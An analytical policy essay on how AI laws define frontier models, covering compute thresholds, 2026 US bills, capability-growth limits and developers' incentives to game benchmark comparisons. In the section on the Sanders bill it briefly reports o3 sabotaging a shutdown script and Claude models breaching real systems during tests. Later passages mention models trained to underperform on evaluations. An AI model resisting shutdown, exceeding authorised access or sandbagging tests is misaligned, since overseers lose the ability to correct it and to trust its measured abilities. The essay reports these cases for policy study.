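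The restriction was less precise about users because it was based on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't verify. As a result, it also cut off Americans whom Lutnick had not meant to restrict. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while a foreign attacker could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. Whether the restriction made anyone safer depends on how much more Fable could have helped the attacker than those models, and the government never published that comparison.

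The reasons went unpublished because officials used a confidential letter, not because they named the models. The EU can also designate a single model, but it does so under published criteria, and the developer can later ask for a reassessment. American officials could likewise have named Fable 5 and published the test results that set it apart. The letter, rather than the naming, also made the restriction hard to challenge. It explained how to apply for a licence but gave no standard for granting one, so Anthropic could not show that it met the standard or that a rival failed it.

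Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to stop. Anthropic itself negotiated instead of suing. That was probably the quicker way to restore its products, but it meant bargaining with the officials who had switched them off. Some of what the company offered, such as computing power for government research, went well beyond the flaw that Amazon had found.

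Naming specific models does, by contrast, cause the loss of coverage. The government made up for some of it through informal pressure, as it did with the release of GPT-5.6, but that works only on companies that need the government's goodwill. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced a tool that it said equalled Mythos. American officials could not have stopped 360 with a letter to Anthropic or a request to OpenAI.

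Open-weight models are even harder to restrict after release. Users can remove the classifiers. Fortune (2026) predicted that an open model would match Fable's hacking ability within months. The law firm Paul, Weiss doubted that Mythos would stay unique and warned that action after release might not work against open models. Lutnick could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the only copies were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

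## The 2026 bills and the turn to other baselines

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress began writing the kind of general rule that the Commerce Department had lacked in June. Earlier drafters had favoured comparison with the leading models. In model legislation from 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, classed a system as "high-concern" if its capabilities were "at or very near the frontier of AI development" (quoted in Zvi's *RTFB*). The newer proposals mostly use other baselines, such as compute, company size or human ability.

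### Compute and company size

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

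The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, uses the same number. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. The bill defines a frontier model as a "foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and heavier duties depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months.

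| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

An earlier draft from June 2026 included a revenue test in its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill moves that test to the upper tiers, so a small company with a very large model must at least report on it. Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, still described the targets as a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That description fits the top tier,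 since few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years.

A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If $T$ is the current compute threshold and $T^*$ is the level that the official thinks best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the new threshold is

$$T_{\text{new}} = \max(T,\, T^*).$$

The bill tells the official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the official cannot do. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with an eighth of the compute. The one-way rule protects companies below the threshold from suddenly being covered and leaves any such expansion to Congress. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom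 supports the bill, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. He was praising the bill's outside verifiers, who must keep their methods up to date, although the threshold for who gets verified still cannot be lowered without Congress.

The bill does contain a comparison, but it uses it to define catastrophic risk, not to decide which models are covered. A catastrophic risk can arise when a model gives "not publicly available" help with a weapon. The definition excludes information available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook to show that its model adds nothing, but apparently not a rival's chatbot. This stops each company from citing the last dangerous release to excuse its own. The two phrases leave a gap, because help from a free open-weight model is arguably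 "publicly available" even though the exclusion does not mention it.

Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three main bills, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the Act's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The most advanced model may not be the most dangerous, as the earlier debate over overtaken models showed. This difference matters more under a licensing law than under a reporting law, because a company wrongly included in a licensing scheme has to keep its product off the market until an official agrees, rather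 than just file some reports, as it would in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier.

### Sacks and the threshold of 10^25

The best-known complaint about a compute threshold in 2026 concerned a draft bill that had not been introduced. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers the confidential draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would examine the laboratories and their frontier models, and the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

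David Sacks, who had defended the June restriction on Anthropic's models, replied on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The answer to his question is no. Training used about twice that much compute for GPT-4 in 2022 and about fifty times that much for Grok 4. The prediction about Silicon Valley is harder to judge. At the rough prices used earlier for California's cost floor, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $4 million at the end of 2026 and a little over $2 million two years later. Plenty of start-ups could afford such a run, but most have no reason to do one because they build on models that others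 have trained.

His prediction would be much stronger if a start-up had to count the compute that went into the model it started from. The FRONTIER Act is unclear on this because it adds up "the original training run" and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" without specifying whether the same developer must have done both. With that wording and a threshold of 10^25, a three-person company that briefly fine-tuned a large open-weight model might become a frontier developer. A sentence limiting the count to the company's own compute would fix this.

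No supporter of the draft is known to have answered Sacks on the 10^25 threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the draft contained "sensible policies", but the company gave that statement to Politico before Sacks posted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft, but in response to safety advocates who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. A supporter could have replied to Sacks that 10^25 was never meant to mark the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the leading models with less than half that much compute, so a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would also miss the next efficient model. That reply is decent, but a supporter who made it could no longer use "frontier" to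 describe who the draft covers.

### A limit on how fast capabilities grow

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the covered systems as "frontier models" and "the most powerful AI systems", without giving a number. Jacobs promised that the law would be "built to adapt as the technology changes".

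The draft gives its most unusual power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. As Hashim and colleagues quote the draft, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

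This provision compares a model with an earlier one, so it needs most of the parts of any definition by comparison, plus a period of time. If $b$ is the baseline model, $g$ the permitted growth per month and $\Delta t$ the months since the baseline was set, a new model $x$ is within the limit when

$$m(x) \le m(b) + g\,\Delta t.$$

The quoted text names CAISI as the judge and leaves $m$, $b$ and $g$ to be set later. It also seems to have the company write the bound it must obey, presumably under CAISI's supervision.

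The choice of baseline would determine which companies can compete. Suppose CAISI allowed an increase of six points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the recent pace. The table shows the highest score each of three hypothetical companies could reach after a year.

| Company | Best model now | Baseline: the company's own best model | Baseline: the industry's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
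| Leader | 166 | 172 | 172 |
| Follower | 150 | 156 | 172 |
| Newcomer | None | No baseline | 172 |

If each company is compared with itself, the follower stays 16 points behind for as long as the rule lasts, and the newcomer either has no limit or cannot start. If every company is compared with the leader, the follower may gain 22 points in a year, a jump that a growth limit is presumably meant to prevent. The industry baseline is still the better choice for a regulator worried about what the best models can do. The company baseline makes more sense if the regulator worries that a laboratory will improve its models faster than it can test them.

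Compliance would also be hard to measure, because two models near the top of Epoch AI's index have to differ by about four points before the difference is clearly real. A company that gained one point a month under a limit of half a point a month would take eight months to exceed the limit by that much, and by then it would probably have released another model or two. Evaluators could shorten the delay by running more tests. They would be well placed to do so, since the draft would embed government staff inside the companies and have them test models before internal use and before release. This access would also let them include private models in the baseline, which outsiders cannot do.

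Whether a limit applies can depend on the metric it uses. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, while capability indexes showed no similar acceleration. A limit based on loss would have sharply restricted development that year, while one based on benchmark scores might hardly have applied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June review of a federal oversight framework, objected that there were no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, or even hacking ability. The framework left CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the firms being measured. The SAFE draft depends on CAISI in much the same way.

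Limiting inputs avoids most of this, because a company can count its chips. But a limit on compute does not stop capability from growing. Effective compute has been growing about fourteenfold a year, and if CAISI froze training compute, better algorithms would still raise effective compute almost threefold a year. If AI systems doing research cut the halving time for algorithmic progress from eight months to three, effective compute would grow sixteenfold a year, faster than today, even with no additional training compute. Limits on inputs and human oversight of research only work together, which is probably why the draft includes both.

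Timing weakens the proposal more than any of these gaps. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the leading models improved by a point a month, they would gain 18 points in that time, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If CAISI then took the best existing model as its baseline, every gain companies made during those 18 months would also raise their future limit.

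Other people who want to slow the frontier have tried to avoid measuring growth. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating the time at which "AIs above a specified capability level" are developed. That amounts to a timetable of fixed thresholds. A company that falls behind the timetable may catch up later, whereas under a limit based on its own last model it would lose any permitted growth it had not used.

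In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislative principles, including one that would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every four months, a 90-day wait leaves about one month in which each model can help build its successor, while a 14-day wait leaves about three and a half. Enforcing the wait does not require measuring capability, but someone must decide when a further-trained version of an old model counts as a new one, and a company in a hurry would have an incentive to call it an update.

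### "Match or exceed" human ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses human abilities as its baseline, on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

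The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would look for dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes it as a Cabinet-level department. A person who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

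Critics say this would outlaw products already on sale. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI, citing the bill's list of "precursor" traits. The critics are right that current models have shown the two dangerous capabilities in the sponsors' summary. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Jacobs cited such incidents in support of her own bill. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was supposed to shut it down. An "unauthorized" cyberattack also takes the same skill as an authorised security test, so any model good enough to test a bank's defences with permission is capable of attacking the bank without it.

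It is less clear what would happen to those models, because the sponsors have described it in two ways. In the summary, the agency supervises the *removal* of dangerous capabilities and the *destruction* of superintelligence, so a model that can hack would have to lose that ability but could then stay on the market. But Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the Act would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Whether the criticism is fair or overstated depends on whether the Act would outlaw such models or let them stay on the market once the ability is removed.

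The summary comes closest to an answer from the sponsors, since it treats these traits as faults to correct. Casar has also said that AI models are already too powerful to control properly. If that is the sponsors' view, the bill is meant to cover some existing models, and the critics have described it correctly without refuting the case for it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would restrict an activity, so enforcing it would not require comparing a model with a human being.

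Even without a list of traits, the comparison with humans may cover current models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems that most people could not solve. The leading models matched human performance across a broad range of tasks some time ago, if "human" means an ordinary adult and "tasks" means written ones. They had not done so if "human" means a competent professional doing a whole job, at least in Hong's trial, where no model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The summary fits both readings, and a court applying a law with prison sentences would want to know which one Congress meant.

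Hawley and Blumenthal handled the same idea more cautiously in 2025. Their bill uses compute to decide which systems are covered and then has the Department of Energy evaluate whether AI could reach superintelligence, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. This makes superintelligence a research question rather than the definition of a crime, where a vague concept would do more harm.

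### From GPT-4 to human ability

The campaigners made this change before Congress did. In October 2025, two and a half years after its letter on GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill that quotes both demands in support of a moratorium on building AI data centres, which needs no baseline model.

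Human ability avoids the problem that made GPT-4 useless as a threshold, because competitors cannot overtake it within a year and no company can withdraw it from service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Supporters could also keep every AI product they already used. The statement sets a far higher threshold than the Sanders bill, which covers a system that merely matches "human" performance on a broad range of tasks. A model as good as a typical office worker at most desk jobs would be illegal under the bill but far below the statement's threshold.

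A human baseline makes it unclear when a laboratory has to stop. In March 2023 every laboratory knew whether it was planning a successor to GPT-4. In 2026 a laboratory can sincerely say that its next model will not outperform all humans at nearly everything, and then say the same about the model after that. Testing against a human baseline is also slow and expensive. Even METR has had to estimate how long people would need for most of its longest tasks, and those tasks take hours. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" would include projects that take people years.

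Proposals meant to be enforced therefore kept a compute limit. PauseAI's proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations and any others expected to surpass GPT-4. MIRI published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The draft also defines superintelligence, roughly as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, but inspectors would only count a run's operations and would not have to apply that definition.

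The table applies each wording to three training runs, each an exact repeat of an existing model.

| Repeated run | Compute (FLOP) | 2023 letter | PauseAI | MIRI's draft agreement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8×10^23 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10^24 | Depends on the metric | Needs approval | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | Paused | Needs approval | Prohibited | Allowed |

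MIRI's limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, so it would prohibit people from reproducing most of the useful models on the market. The public would find this much harder to accept than a pause at the level of the best product. The limit would also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a run of 10^24 operations could match the original GPT-4 after about 35 months, or by early 2026. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would have to judge which research that covers, and they cannot do so by counting operations.

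## What developers gain by disputing a comparison

When a rule depends on whose model is better, developers can dispute the answer. An inspector who counts operations doesn't have to make that judgment. Whether developers gain from a dispute depends on how burdensome it is to be covered by the rule and which models are in the baseline.

### A game with two firms

In a game with invented numbers, two equally skilled firms compete in a market where leading is worth 10 and coming second is worth nothing. A rule covers only the leader. If coverage costs 4 for tests and reports, the leader still gains 6, so both firms try to lead. If coverage means a pause that costs 15, the leader loses 5, so each firm would rather release a model just below its rival's. They can't both be second, so whichever is ahead has a reason to hold back or to argue that the other one leads.

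A firm could also sell a model just below its rival's and keep a better one for its own research, which is worth 3. The table shows a firm's payoff under four rules, first with coverage at 4 and then at 15.

| Rule | Lead the market | Release just below the rival | The same, with a better model kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the leader among released models | 6 / −5 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Covers the leader, counting unreleased models | 6 / −5 | 0 / 0 | −1 / −12 |
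| Covers models above a named baseline that both firms have passed | 6 / −5 | −4 / −15 | −1 / −12 |
| Covers models above the best of 12 months ago | 6 / −5 | −4 / −15 | −1 / −12 |

Under a named baseline, a firm can no longer avoid coverage by coming second. If coverage means a pause, both firms do best by stopping at the baseline, where one of them can still lead the market and earn the full 10. Both then have an interest in persuading the regulator that the baseline model was very good.

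A lagged baseline has the same effect at first. But if one firm goes ahead and accepts the pause, its model enters the baseline a year later. The other firm can then match that model without being covered, so each firm would like its rival to go first.

If the comparison counts unreleased models, a firm no longer gains by hiding one, provided that the pause applies to the whole firm. If the pause applied only to the leading model, a firm could keep a stronger model unreleased as the official leader and sell its second-best model, which the pause would not cover.

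Now suppose that a firm can dispute its coverage at a cost of 1, and wins with probability $p$. If coverage means a pause, a firm that leads and disputes can expect

$$10 - 15(1-p) - 1 = 15p - 6,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 0.4. A pause that would otherwise deter a firm from leading therefore stops deterring it once the comparison is vague enough to give it a 40% chance of winning the argument. When coverage costs only 4, disputing is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.25, but the firm would build the leading model either way.

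### Five moves and the evidence that would expose them

A firm that wants to stay outside a rule has several ways to make its model look less advanced.

| Move | How it works | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the metric | The firm cites the measure on which its model is behind | Internal documents showing that it relies on a different measure for its own decisions |
| Reporting weak results | It tests the model with little thinking time, poor tools or training to underperform | An outsider's test at the best settings, and logs of every run the firm made |
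| Splitting or renaming a release | It presents one advance as several small ones, or a new model as an update | Records of which weights each product uses and how much training each version had |
| Keeping the best model internal | It releases only a weaker version | Compute records, logs of staff use and interviews with employees |
| Pointing to a rival's equal | It argues that a model outside the rule can do the same things | A test of both models on the same tasks, with the settings agreed beforehand |

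Developers can have innocent reasons for all five. Companies rename products to sell them, and a laboratory may keep a model internal because it hasn't finished the safety tests. Proving that a firm acted strategically therefore usually takes evidence of what it knew as well as what it did.

Developers also have the opposite incentive, which is to make a model look as advanced as possible in order to sell it. In the best-documented case of a developer influencing a comparison, the developer was trying to make its model look more advanced.

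### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, the larger of which was Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The score put that version in second place, but it was not the version people could download.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth place when LMArena corrected for length and style. The version Meta had released came 32nd.

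In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to please human voters. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta seems to have exploited a gap in the rules rather than broken them, and LMArena changed its policy afterwards.

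Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because of early technical problems at the services running the models. Measurement problems can lower a model's score. The Decoder reports that Scout, the smaller model, rose from 36 to 43 on the Artificial Analysis index mainly because the testers began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". But such problems cannot explain the Arena result, because Meta had entered a different model from the one it released.

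In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further. He told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Decoder, that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start his own company, but an admission from someone that senior is strong evidence that the selection was deliberate.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* retrospectively ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release date. A model called Maverick could therefore rank second, 15th or 32nd. A rule covering the top five models would have included Maverick if it used Meta's advertised score, but not if it used either of the other two results.

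### Private testing on the Arena leaderboard

Meta had also tested many more versions than the two that became public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It used a sample of comparisons collected early in 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under aliases. Meta had 27 of these in the month before Llama 4's release, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. A developer could test many variants this way and release only the one with the highest score.

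This raises scores even if the variants are equally good. If each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$, the best of $n$ equal variants will on average appear better than it is by

$$\Delta_n = \sigma\, e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes per variant the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 would gain about 14 points from luck.

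That is close to the 11 points that LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates for the same case. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the gain from luck disappears as new votes come in. Both objections are fair, but real variants also differ in quality, and the gain from picking the one voters like best doesn't disappear. LMArena regards picking the favorite as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. For a regulator, it is a benefit only if the variant voters prefer is also the most capable, and the experimental Maverick suggests it may not be.

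Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena answers that the error ranges for the identical pair overlap, so the difference is noise. This is true, but a company benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher of two scores. Willison similarly complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best scorer.

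Access to Arena's data can also help developers raise a score. When the researchers increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard itself. The result is better evidence of how much a developer can improve one score without making the model more capable in general.

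The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised. LMArena says that a policy it published in March 2024 allowed every developer to test models privately, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

A developer trying to avoid a rule could use the same method in reverse and publish the lowest score. The lowest-scoring of 27 equal variants would appear about 12 points weaker than it is. No developer is known to have done this.

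### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". This surprised people who believed the company had promised not to push the frontier forward. People disputed whether Anthropic had made that promise and whether Opus broke it.

The written record contains no such promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made further scaling depend on adequate safety measures, but did not commit the company to staying behind its rivals. By contrast, a leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Even some critics accepted that Anthropic had never publicly ruled out advancing the frontier.

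The evidence for a promise comes from people's memories of private conversations with Dario Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, came away with the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation in late October 2022 that left him expecting Anthropic to build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. But an Anthropic employee remembered looking into the company's strategy before joining and never getting that impression.

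Two people independently reached similar conclusions, which is fairly good evidence that Amodei said something like this. It is much weaker evidence that he made a binding commitment, because he may have been describing a plan that changed once ChatGPT intensified the competition. The remembered wording was also vague, since nobody specified the margin implied by "meaningfully".

Whether Opus advanced the frontier depends on which version of GPT-4 it is compared with. Anthropic's table mostly used the original model from March 2023. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reports that Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The difference is about 56 questions out of 14,042, which is small enough to be chance. The article identified the GPT-4 model as GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer version, so even a specialist reader could mistake the baseline.

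Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Opus on the benchmarks with published results for both models. It also scored higher on an independent test of 267 word puzzles, by 31.0 to 27.3. Opus was probably ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score. Some early users found Opus slightly better in their own work.

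Critics argued that Anthropic had been misleading either way, because Opus had either advanced the frontier or not deserved its advertising. A very small lead weakens this argument, since a model can be narrowly ahead without advancing the frontier "meaningfully". But this defence came mostly from outside commenters, along with one or two employees. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it had still not clarified what, if anything, it had promised. The silence may have let Anthropic keep the goodwill of people who believed in the promise without being bound by it, but it doesn't show that the company intended this.

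### Customers, regulators and honest disagreement

The clearest sign of strategic disputing would be a company telling customers that its model leads while telling a regulator that it doesn't. Public evidence of this is scarce, largely because companies make their claims to regulators in private. For Llama 4, we can compare only two kinds of public claim. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's materials, treats the Arena score and phrases such as "best in its class" as marketing, and separates them from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation, which are also Meta's own figures.

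Anthropic came closest to this pattern in June 2026, when it advertised Mythos 5's lead in cybersecurity but defended Fable 5 by pointing to other models' abilities. Both claims could be true, so a company can emphasise its lead to one audience and its rivals' abilities to another without saying anything false.

Many disputes over rank could be honest disagreements. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They found that in 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher-ranked model's lead was no larger than chance could explain. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, so two developers could sincerely disagree about which of their models was better.

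Yang and Chen also calculated how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before a published lead lost its statistical support. If a company makes 27 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them amount to between 5 and 19 independent attempts in the scenarios they considered. One third-place model's lead passed the ordinary test but lost its support if the developer had tried just three variants. Another lead that passed, from a later version of the leaderboard, kept its support under every correction they displayed.

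This result applies to models ranked next to each other on a crowded list of open models, where small gaps are expected. It doesn't justify disputing a large gap or entering a special model under a familiar name.

The evidence therefore shows that developers have been strategically selective in their marketing, most clearly with Llama 4, but there is no proven case of a developer understating a model to escape a rule. Altman's 2023 complaint that the pause letter lacked technical detail, Anthropic's June 2026 argument and Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold all suited the people who made them, and all were at least partly correct. No provider is publicly known to have contested its classification in the EU.

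This may be partly because few rules have burdened firms much so far. Most resembled the game with coverage at 4, in which firms want to lead and to be seen leading. A licensing law or a mandatory pause would be closer to the game with coverage at 15, so firms' good behaviour over the past three years is a poor guide to how they would act under either.

### Remedies

Outside testing deals with most of the five moves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics, not just check the company's, and to examine models that a company uses only internally. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides, while the second adds more access to non-public information. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible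 yet. An auditor today could catch a company that tested its model at poor settings, but might miss a stronger model that the company was determined to hide.

A fixed test set, with tools and time limits set in advance, prevents a company from choosing whichever metric suits it. But it also lets developers train for the test or fail it on purpose, and the ArenaHard experiment shows how much targeted training can change a score. Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly would help. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that training compute is harder to manipulate, though it misses efficient models.

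Publishing every result would help more, because it exposes a company that picks its best score as well as one that picks its worst. Singh and colleagues proposed this for Arena, along with a limit on how many variants a developer could test at once, such as three. LMArena made the milder promise that, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

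A standing index, which an independent body calculates for all models by the same method, is harder to influence with a single customised entry. Epoch AI's index, launched some months after the dispute, places Maverick well below the second place that Meta's customised entry reached on Arena. But an index can rank only the models that its testers can run, so it does not stop a developer from keeping its best model internal. Scout's seven-point jump also shows that testers' decisions about marking can change a score by more than the differences a rule depends on.

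The burden of proof matters most when two models are too close to separate, because whoever bears it loses a tie. In the invented game, suppose the firm would win 70% of disputes if the regulator had to prove that the firm's model led, but only 20% if the firm had to prove that it didn't. If a pause reduced the firm's payoff by 15, leading and disputing would be worth 4.5 to the firm under the first rule and −3 under the second, so only the second would deter it. The EU already places the burden on the developer.

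If developers must prove that their models are behind the baseline, some models that are behind will still be covered because their developers can't prove it, and small companies can least afford the tests. A drafter could limit this problem by placing the burden on the developer only when its model scores within a stated margin of the baseline, such as four points on Epoch AI's index. The regulator would bear the burden for models that score lower.
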